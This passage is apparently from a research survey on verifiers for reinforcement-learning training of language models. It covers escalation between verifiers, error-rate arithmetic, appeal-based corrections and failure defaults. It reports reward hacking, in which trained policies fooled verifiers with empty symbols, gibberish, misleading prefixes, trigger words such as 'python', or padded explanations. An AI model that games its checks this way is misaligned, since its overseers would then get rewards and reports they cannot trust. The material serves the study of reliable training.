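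A system should choose which cases to pass to a stronger verifier based on the errors the weaker one tends to make. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the stronger verifier should recheck their rejections. With test suites, it should recheck acceptances, because they mostly err by accepting programs with bugs the tests don't cover. Either kind of system can also send the stronger verifier cases that got no verdict.

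Disagreement between two verifiers is a fourth trigger, but both have to judge every response. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 18% of responses, which go to a third verifier. They are both wrong on another 1%, which never reach the third verifier, and that share grows if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If no third verifier is available, it is probably better to reject the response, since in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, most of the responses on which verifiers disagreed were incorrect.

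The trigger also determines how many calls the stronger verifier receives. If the first tier accepts 20% of responses, rechecking rejections takes four times as many calls as rechecking acceptances. As the policy improves, the first tier accepts more responses, so rechecking rejections takes fewer calls and rechecking acceptances takes more.

Rechecking rejections also becomes more worthwhile as the policy solves more problems. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The share of rejected answers that are correct rises from 2.4% when the policy solves 20% of problems to 29% when it solves 80%. A developer could therefore start by rechecking rejections only on prompts where the policy already does well.

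A response that fails a format check usually shouldn't go to the stronger verifier. If responses without a boxed answer are sent to a language model that is easier to fool than the rule checker, training can reward the policy for leaving out the box.

### Accepting on either verdict or only on both

Rechecking rejections means accepting a response if either verifier accepts it. Write f₁ and f₂ for the false-positive rates of the two verifiers and n₁ and n₂ for their false-negative rates. If their errors are independent, given whether the response is correct, the combined rates are

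false positives = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

false negatives = n₁ × n₂

Rechecking acceptances means accepting a response only if both verifiers do, and the formulas swap roles:

false positives = f₁ × f₂

false negatives = n₁ + (1 − n₁) × n₂

Each kind of escalation reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a rule checker and a language-model verifier judged 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the problems in MATH-500. The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

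Cai and colleagues give these errors as percentages of all 500 responses. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without saying this, so the J of 0.50 calculated from them for the model verifier is too high. That verifier was wrong on 249 of the 500 responses, about as often as random guessing would be, and its J was at most 0.04, whatever share of the responses was correct.

The table assumes that half were correct, which is close to the model's reported accuracy of 52.0%, and that the two verifiers' errors are independent.

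| Accept if | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule checker accepts | 0 of 250 | 52 of 250 | 0.79 |
| The model verifier accepts | 168 of 250 | 81 of 250 | 0.00 |
| Either accepts | 168 of 250 | 17 of 250 | 0.26 |
| Both accept | 0 of 250 | 116 of 250 | 0.54 |

Both ways of adding this verifier make the reward worse. Mistaking the shares for rates makes the damage look much smaller than it is, because J would then appear to fall only from 0.90 to 0.65 when the model verifier rechecks rejections.

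A better second verifier reverses the result. Cai and colleagues also measured TinyV, a 1.5B model for rechecking rejected answers, on rejections made during training. It accepted 93% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. At those rates, using it to recheck every answer rejected by the same rule checker would raise J from 0.79 to 0.96.

The formulas give a simple test for when rechecking rejections raises J:

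n₁ × (1 − n₂) > (1 − f₁) × f₂

The left side is the share of correct responses that the second verifier recovers, and the right side is the share of wrong responses it newly accepts. For example, a rule checker might miss 10% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones. If the second verifier recovers 90% of the missed responses, its false-positive rate must be below 9%.

A second verifier can pass this test even if most of the rejections it overturns were correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses to hard problems are correct, and the second verifier has a false-positive rate of 5%. It recovers 9 correct answers and accepts 45 wrong ones. J rises from 0.90 to 0.94, but nearly a third of the responses that now earn a reward are wrong. If those 45 wrong answers share a trigger, the policy can learn it from them.

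The rates must also come from the cases that the second verifier will judge, which are harder than average. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. An average over all problems would be a poor guide to that verifier's usefulness on escalated cases.

Even a chain made only of rules can introduce errors. One audit in their survey found a multi-stage checker that accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or larger. One stage presumably allowed a small relative error, and because any stage could accept a response, the whole checker was as lenient as that stage.

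For code, the second tier can be a longer test suite. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so requiring programs to pass both suites would have removed about as many good programs as bad ones. Tests written by language models can be worse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of such tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

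### Rechecking rejections in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a rule-then-model system in training. They first measured three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. In a separate check on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, so false negatives are likely to become more common as policies improve.

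Their combined system applies a rule-based checker first and sends only the answers that checker rejects to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier. On rejected answers from the problem set used for training, this model accepted half of the correct ones, and three in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most correct answers had already passed the rule-based checker, so more than 98% of the answers the combined system accepted were still correct. The share of correct answers it recognised rose by about 3 percentage points.

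Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each system, raising its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the combined system. Training with the combined system took 25.7% longer. The gap in scores did not shrink when both runs continued, so training longer with rules alone would probably not have closed it. The combined system's largest gain over rules alone was on AIME 2024, from 15.3 to 20.4, while its gain on the much easier GSM8K was only half a point. In general science, where the rule-based checker recognised only 47% of correct answers, the combined system led by 3.6 points.

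Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain from the study by Xu and colleagues that introduced TinyV. Repairing the rule checker's false negatives raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The unrepaired checker also slowed training at first.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Since a mediocre verifier had helped, Huang and colleagues tried to improve it by fine-tuning the same 1.5B model on verification. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on rejected answers but a worse source of reward. At around step 450, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Even the best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6, barely above rules alone. On a second training set, the average fell from 58.7 to 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier.

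The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The rule checker always rejected these answers, but because the system accepted a response if either verifier did, they then went to the other verifier, which they could fool.

Huang and colleagues then built 13 kinds of deceptive answer from such tricks and tried them on many verifiers, three of which are shown in the table. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were accepted. Both are measured only on answers that the rules had rejected. The next three columns give the share of deceptive answers that each verifier accepted. A misleading prefix is text such as a claim that the answer is correct.

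| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading prefixes | Hacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

The first two verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while xVerify gives only the verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in the response can steer the written reasoning, and that a model without this step is harder to attack. They trained a policy with xVerify as the second tier, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy's final score on AIME 2024 was 21.7, slightly above the run with the untrained model. Size alone can't explain xVerify's resistance, because a 0.5B version was almost as hard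 to fool. But the verifiers also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that written reasoning is the weakness.

The untrained verifier accepted almost a quarter of the empty answers, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. A stronger policy or a longer run might expose it, so a gain of 2.3 points in one run doesn't establish that this verifier is safe to use.

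A format check could block the simplest of these tricks by filtering out answers that contain no letters or digits before they are escalated. Passing only the final answer to the second verifier, instead of the whole response, would also remove some opportunities for tricks. Neither measure would stop a trick that looks like an ordinary answer.

### Using appeals to correct the update

Cai and colleagues instead propose using the second verifier to estimate how often the rule checker rejects correct answers. They send it a random 10% of the checker's rejections, which they call appeals, and the training code adjusts the update for the estimated error rate. The second verifier checks far fewer cases, and one wrong verdict from a fooled verifier has little effect on the estimate.

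If r is the checker's verdict (1 or 0), their backward correction replaces it with

corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. The expected reward is then exactly 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. But the correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by J amplifies the noise. In the reported measurements, the correction roughly tripled the variance of the update.

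The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by

weight = r − (1 − false-negative rate)

In the example, a pass gets +0.2 and a failure −0.8. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. An incorrect one averages −0.7. The policy improves because the update makes incorrect responses less likely, while passes of correct responses offset wrong rejections on average.

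Since centring and scaling within a group would cancel both corrections, Cai and colleagues skip that step and use the corrected values directly.

They compared five conditions on four models, with TinyV as the second verifier. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Model verifier only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
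| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals without a correction did worse than rules alone on three of the four models. Huang and colleagues' results may differ because they rechecked every rejection. A system that rechecks only a tenth can recover at most a tenth of the wrongly rejected answers, and it treats identical answers differently. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct but in a format that the rule checker rejects. Without appeals, all eight are rejected and the group provides no signal. If one of the four wins an appeal, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other three get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. Correct answers still get a higher advantage on average, but the update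 is noisy.

The quality of the second verifier also matters. When Cai and colleagues replaced TinyV with the larger CompassVerifier-3B on the smallest Qwen model, appeals alone averaged 33.0, 1.4 points above rules alone. Adding the forward correction raised the average to 34.9.

The corrected runs beat rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models, but knowing the error rate may explain little of this gain. The forward correction subtracts a constant from every verdict. Cai and colleagues note that, in theory, this doesn't change the average update, so a wrong estimate of the rate would introduce no bias. When they replaced the true rate of 20% with wrong rates between 10% and 30%, accuracy hardly changed.

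Unlike the others, the corrected runs also don't centre rewards within the group, so when every response in a group fails, each gets the same negative weight instead of an advantage of zero. Separating this effect from any benefit of the estimate would take a run that replaces the estimate with an arbitrary constant and makes no appeals. Cai and colleagues also describe the role of the appeals inconsistently. In one appendix, a successful appeal also changes the reward, but in another, TinyV's verdicts are used only to estimate the rate.

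Their experiments with artificial errors show much larger effects. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the smallest Qwen model averaged 20.4 without correction, no better than before training, compared with 31.6 with the forward correction and 31.8 with a perfect verifier. But random errors at this rate did far more damage here than the delay that Egashira and colleagues mostly observed, so the uncorrected setup may have been unusually fragile. Results also varied between runs. The same model, trained with perfect rewards and eight rollouts, averaged 31.8 in one comparison and 33.5 in another, a gap almost as large as the gain from appeals and correction. The best evidence that the gain is real is that it appeared on four models.

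Correcting the update also can't undo an exploit, because appeals recheck only the answers that the rule checker rejects. Cai and colleagues found that the corrections still helped when the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, but they did not test a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger.

### Undecided cases and human audits

A developer can run the second verifier three times and use its verdict only when all three runs agree. If each run has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the runs agree on 73% of responses and are all wrong on 0.1%. The developer can leave the other 27% out of the update or send them to a person. Repetition doesn't help against systematic errors, because a trick that fools the verifier every time also produces three matching verdicts. For long proofs, asking the verifier to identify the faulty step is more useful,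 since a person or another model can then check that step without grading the whole proof again.

Even a quarter of the responses would be far too many for people to read. They contribute more by grading a random sample of escalated cases, which shows how far to trust the tier below. If the second verifier accepts a share s of the correct answers sent to it and a share f of the wrong ones, and overturns a share p of all the rejections it sees, then

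share of rejections that were correct = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

In one of the runs by Cai and colleagues, TinyV overturned 27.5% of the rejections it reviewed. With s at 93% and f at 3%, the formula gives an estimate that 27.2% of the rejected answers were correct, so the adjustment hardly matters. If f were 20%, the same overturn rate would mean that only 10% were correct, and a developer who used the unadjusted rate would overestimate the checker's mistakes almost threefold.

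*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 400 responses to audit a symbolic checker. A sample of that size measures common errors reasonably well. If the true error rate is 3%, the estimate will usually fall between about 1% and 5%. The sample is much less useful for finding rare exploits, because a trick that appears in one response in a thousand is absent from two thirds of such samples.

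Their results also show how much a strict checker's rejections can distort a measurement. They gave six models 354 mathematics problems and chose symbolic checking because language-model judges may accept invalid answers. Each model tried each problem eight times without help, eight times with an outline of the steps, and eight times with both the outline and the answers to those steps. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the checker accepted none of the 24 attempts, even though the model could solve every step separately. The range fell to between 24% and 37% after they excluded problems that a language model had flagged as grading or format errors.

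When a problem has several correct attempts, a checker making random errors would rarely reject them all. Many of the flagged errors were therefore probably systematic, with the checker failing on the same kind of answer each time. In training, such a problem would produce only silent groups, however many rollouts the policy sampled, until a second verifier examined the rejections.

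## Do wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections?

When a verdict is missing, a gate that fails open wrongly accepts some responses, and a gate that fails closed wrongly rejects some. The safer rule therefore depends partly on which error does more damage in training.

People who worry more about wrong acceptances point out that the policy can learn to repeat them. A wrong rejection only withholds a reward, and the policy can often still get it by putting the same answer in a form the verifier accepts.

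The argument that wrong rejections do more harm is based on hard problems, where correct responses are rare. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. A perfect verifier gives it an advantage of +2.65. If the verifier wrongly rejects it, all eight rewards are zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the verifier accepts the correct rollout and one wrong one, both get +1.73, so the correct response still becomes more likely. If the verifier accepts a different mistake each time, no single mistake is reinforced much.

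### Random errors at the same J

The example compares one error of each kind, but equal error rates do not produce equal numbers of errors. With both rates at 10%, a group with one correct rollout and seven wrong ones contains on average 0.1 wrong rejections and 0.7 wrong acceptances.

The analysis by Rad and colleagues accounts for this because the expected gap between correct and incorrect responses is J ÷ σ, where σ is the spread of the noisy rewards. Two verifiers can have the same J but a different σ. Rad and colleagues compared two with a J of 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs at random and accepted no wrong ones, while the other accepted 70% of wrong programs at random and rejected no correct ones.

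The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, solved about 13% of the problems before training. At that success rate, the strict verifier accepts 3.9% of responses and the lenient one 73.9%. J ÷ σ is then 1.55 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one. The policy should therefore learn more than twice as fast from the strict verifier. The real difference is smaller because the strict verifier rejects all eight rollouts in 73% of groups. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gap between correct and incorrect responses is 0.75 with the strict verifier and 0.60 with the lenient one.

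If the policy solves 87% of its attempts instead of 13%, the two figures swap exactly. Random wrong acceptances should therefore slow learning more than random wrong rejections on hard prompts, and less on easy ones.

The experimental results match the calculation for hard prompts. After 1,410 training steps, the policy solved 16.0% of held-out problems with the strict verifier, 14.6% with the lenient one and 20.8% with a perfect one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. However, a difference of 1.4 percentage points on one small model is weak evidence for a general rule, and the formula predicts the reverse for a policy that solves most of its prompts.

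Rad and colleagues link the result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies that wrong rejections do more harm at that stage. It predicts that the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct response, and only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Nearly all responses are correct late in training, so a verifier that makes wrong rejections keeps penalising correct responses, while one that makes only wrong acceptances rejects only wrong responses. A policy that solves 16% of problems is far from that stage.

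Egashira and colleagues trained policies that came much closer to it. The task was to add and subtract three to six long decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose within 500 steps from 20.6% to 85.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 16.2% to 93.5% for OLMo3-7B. OLMo reached 80.0% when the verifier randomly rejected half of the correct answers, and 87.4% when the verifier randomly accepted half of the wrong ones. This fits the prediction that wrong rejections do more harm late in training. Qwen's results don't fit it, since Qwen reached 84.1% with wrong rejections and 82.2% with wrong acceptances.

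*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, injected random false positives and false negatives on GSM8K and found that the false negatives did more harm. The formula predicts this result if their policies already solved most of the problems, which is plausible for school-level word problems.

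The runs by Rad and colleagues were too short to test their prediction that random errors merely slow learning as long as J is positive. The prediction also assumes training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, their equations give a final accuracy that depends on J, so more training wouldn't make up for a noisy verifier.

### How much random noise training tolerates

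Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random noise in code training. Later papers cite the study for a tolerance of up to 15% noise, but Plesner et al. warn that their estimates don't establish a general threshold.

They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a group of rollouts. At each rate tested up to 20%, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached without noise. At 30% the score was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The smaller differences are within the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

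Reversing every result in a group is a mild kind of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At 20% noise, that is 60% of the clean value. If all eight rollouts fail every test, reversing the results gives them all full marks, so their advantages are still zero.

Errors in single rollouts do more harm than errors that affect whole groups. When all eight programs in a group fail, one flipped verdict gives a wrong program an advantage of +2.65. At a 10% error rate, at least one flip occurs in 57% of such groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 10% of rollouts individually, the best validation score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 when they flipped 10% of groups and 90.0 without noise. The 86.4 figure is based on only two runs.

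Plesner and colleagues flipped passes and failures at the same rate in their main experiments, so the results don't show which error does more harm. They also ran an exploratory test with unequal rates, but they conclude that its design cannot separate the effects of the two errors. They redrew the noise every time the policy saw a problem, so no wrong program was sure to pass every time.

### Errors with a trigger

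Egashira and colleagues also built verifiers that made the same error whenever a response had a certain property. The table gives the share of held-out questions that the trained policies answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
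| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The wrong rejections did little harm in three of the four runs because the policies changed their formatting. Every wrong acceptance caused a large loss. When the verifier tolerated answers within 10%, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward gave the policy no incentive to become more precise.

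The two words had such different effects because the "Certainly" policy learned to open with the word and then solve the problem much as before, while the "python" policy learned to write a short program and make up its output.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, each with an advantage of +1.73, and six are wrong, each with −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58.

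They then trained a separate policy for each of several dozen three-token phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
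| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases occur in good solutions, so the policy kept solving problems while it learned to use them, but it stopped improving early. The last two have nearly the same conditional advantage, but one was twice as common at the start. That difference was enough for it to take over, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The rarer phrase died out after doing almost no damage. Similarly, the "python" flaw did no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training.

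The sign of J does not predict these collapses. Suppose half of the responses contain "python" and are wrong, and the other half are honest attempts, of which 40% are correct. The verifier accepts every correct response, but also every response with "python", which makes up 62.5% of the wrong ones. J is therefore +0.375, and the formula predicts improvement. But a response with "python" always gets a reward of 1, while an honest attempt gets 0.4 on average, so the policy moves towards "python".

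A trigger does less harm if it sometimes fails. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. That can't be the reason under Egashira and colleagues' definition, because they calculate conditional advantage from a perfect verifier's rewards, which don't depend on how often the trigger works. More likely, honest attempts were soon right more than half the time and from then on earned more reward than using the trigger.

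### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

If the model stops favoring a trigger that fails often enough, occasional checks by a trusted verifier might protect training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by using a perfect verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest.

For the errors that had only stalled training, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten let the policy mostly overcome the stall, though it learned more slowly. For "python", doing so only delayed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

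In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to solve the problem in the same responses. The faulty verifier then accepted every rollout, so its steps had no effect on the policy, which learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. A developer who judged this training by the faulty verifier's acceptance rate would see a perfect score throughout.

Here the stronger verifier judged every response on its steps, whereas the rule-then-model systems in the previous section send it only rejected answers.

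### Leaky tests that did little harm

The triggers in these experiments were artificial. A real test suite can accept many wrong programs even when no single trick works on every task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one group of models with rewards from such a suite, the original MBPP tests, which has about three tests per task. Zhang rewarded the other group for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The two groups were otherwise trained the same way, on the same 250 tasks, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

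Five 400-step training runs with each test suite gave Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct almost the same held-out accuracy. The runs with the larger suite finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on their lead. The gap was this small even though the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Two other small models gave the same overall result.

Zhang inspected all 2,821 programs from these runs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the new ones. By one weighted estimate, 48% were wrong. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of the question, because it compared a suite that accepts too much with one that also rejects too much. Neither suite had a clear advantage on average, even though the held-out score came from the larger kind of suite, which should, if anything, have favoured the runs trained on it.

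The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the tasks. In the largest category, all 55 were different, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs' share of the rewards didn't grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that it still hadn't grown after 800 steps. A program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task usually doesn't help on the next, so the policy had no general strategy to learn.

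These results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks. A stronger policy might find a general trick for passing the same tests, such as working out which inputs they are likely to use. Leaky tests may also have harmed one model, whose accuracy on held-out tasks improved less with them, but this didn't replicate cleanly on the other two.

### Verifiers that overrate and underrate explanations

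With a test suite, even careful inspection gives only an estimate of the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where a program can calculate it exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all. The policy has to state the decision and name the features that caused it.

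A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever the others are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no feature can be left out. The true reward combines precision, the share of named features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with recall, the largest share of any one such reason that the policy named:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

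Long responses and wrong decisions reduce the reward. Suppose three features determine the decision and the policy names eight, including those three. Precision is 0.375 and recall is 1, so the reward is 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision would give full marks.

That sufficiency check is one of seven degraded verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues built. Before training, they audited the verifiers on explanations of known quality. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They also recorded the sign of the average error, which is positive if the verifier overrates explanations and negative if it underrates them.

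They then trained a 4B model for 150 steps with each verifier. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Two figures in the last column are from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
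| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from an audit on the training rules, and the others come from a general set of test explanations. The range for outdated rules depends on which rule is missing.

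With the sufficiency check, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the verifier's average score on the held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall check also rewarded padding. The decision check failed in a different way. Every rollout soon stated the right decision, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

A large underestimate can be harmless. Late in training, the verifier with outdated rules gave scores more than 0.3 below the true ones, yet the policy did as well as with the exact verifier. The outdated verifier still ranked explanations almost correctly, and the group-relative advantage removes an error that affects the whole group equally.

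Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final true reward with the exact verifier, 0.871, minus the final true reward with the degraded one. They found that it roughly followed

damage = slope × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

The slope was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate, a ratio of about 2.3 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal on half of the steps, the damage is 0.18 for an overrating verifier and 0.08 for an underrating one. Their explanation is that the policy can learn to produce the bad explanations that a verifier overrates, whereas underrating good explanations mostly wastes signal.

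Despite the shallower slope, a noisy verifier that misread 30% of features caused damage of 0.23, about as much as the sufficiency check. It had a larger selection error, and its random differences produced a training signal on every step, while the sufficiency check gave identical scores on a third to nearly half of the steps. Even misreading 15% of features left the policy worse than before training. At that rate, 80% of explanations contain at least one mistake, because each has ten features to misread.

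Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, a second model and various training settings. The sufficiency check again did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The slopes fell to 0.565 and 0.175, and the interval for their ratio, from 1.0 to 10.5, barely excludes equal slopes. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller damage, but none accounted for it.

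Overrating and underrating are also not quite the same as wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. The noisy verifier counts as underrating because its scores were too low on average, but it also scored some bad explanations above good ones. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding padding is dangerous, but weaker evidence about a pass-or-fail verifier that sometimes rejects correct work.

### Does exploitability explain the results?

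Gupta and Joshi reconcile such findings by arguing that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This explains why MBPP's tests accepted many wrong programs with little effect on held-out accuracy, while accepting the word "python" destroyed the policy's ability to do arithmetic. It also explains why the same flaw can harm one policy and not another. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments, the sufficiency check did almost no damage to a weakly prepared model (0.017) but clear damage to the same model after more supervised training (0.087).

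The error rate still matters when the policy can't exploit the errors. Rejecting half of the correct answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, and misreading 30% of features did as much harm as a verifier that the policy had learned to exploit. Gupta and Joshi themselves cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B, however, tolerated flips on 40% of questions. They also acknowledge that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is limited.

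The explanation also risks becoming circular if developers can only tell whether an error is exploitable by training a policy and seeing whether it exploits the error. Conditional advantage and starting frequency partly solve this problem, because developers can measure both before training, but only for triggers they already suspect.

Specific features of an answer can trigger wrong rejections too, and the policy may avoid rejection in unwanted ways. The checker that rejected English answers made Qwen switch to Chinese, but OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

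### The default for a missing verdict

If missing verdicts are random and rare, failing closed and failing open lower J by the same small amount, so the choice between them hardly matters. At higher rates, the formula implies that failing closed is better on hard prompts and failing open is better on easy ones, but experimental support for this is mixed.

If the policy can cause the missing verdict, for example with an endless loop, failing open creates a trigger much like "python". The loop might disappear on prompts that the policy usually solves, as "let me verify" did, but on hard prompts honest attempts earn too little reward to displace it. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that policies able to modify their verifier hack it most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

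Failing closed limits the damage only if the policy has another way to earn the reward with a correct response. The policies lost little when the checker rejected one way of writing formulas, because they could use another. If a checker times out on every correct answer to some type of problem, the policy learns nothing about that type. Failing closed can also worsen an existing problem. Rad and colleagues' software gave truncated responses a reward of 0, which they suspect lowered J further in runs where the policy was already deteriorating and writing longer responses.

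Zero is the only fixed reward for a missing verdict that never makes causing a timeout more rewarding than an honest attempt. Any higher reward has to stay below what an honest attempt earns on average, which varies by prompt. A reward of 0.5 is low enough on a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, but even 0.1 is too high on one it solves 5% of the time. Failing closed, which means giving a missing verdict zero reward, is therefore the safer default wherever the policy can cause the missing verdict. Where it clearly can't, as when a server crashes, abstaining avoids both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

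## Are several verifiers harder to game than one?

Most of the exploits described so far had to fool only one verifier. In an ensemble, several verifiers judge the same requirement, whereas in a set of gates each check covers a different one. The case for ensembles is that verifiers have different weaknesses. A wrong answer that opens with a stock phrase may fool one verifier, but it earns nothing if a second verifier must also approve it and the phrase has no effect on that one. A policy that cheats therefore needs a trick that works on every verifier, but a correct answer still passes if the verifiers are competent.

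How much protection this gives depends on how the training code combines the verdicts and on how often the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. The table shows the combined error rates if the verifiers err independently of one another, both on correct responses and on incorrect ones.

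| Rule | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Two, both must accept | 1% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Two, either may accept | 19% | 1% | 0.80 |
| Three, all must accept | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |
| Three, any may accept | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.73 |
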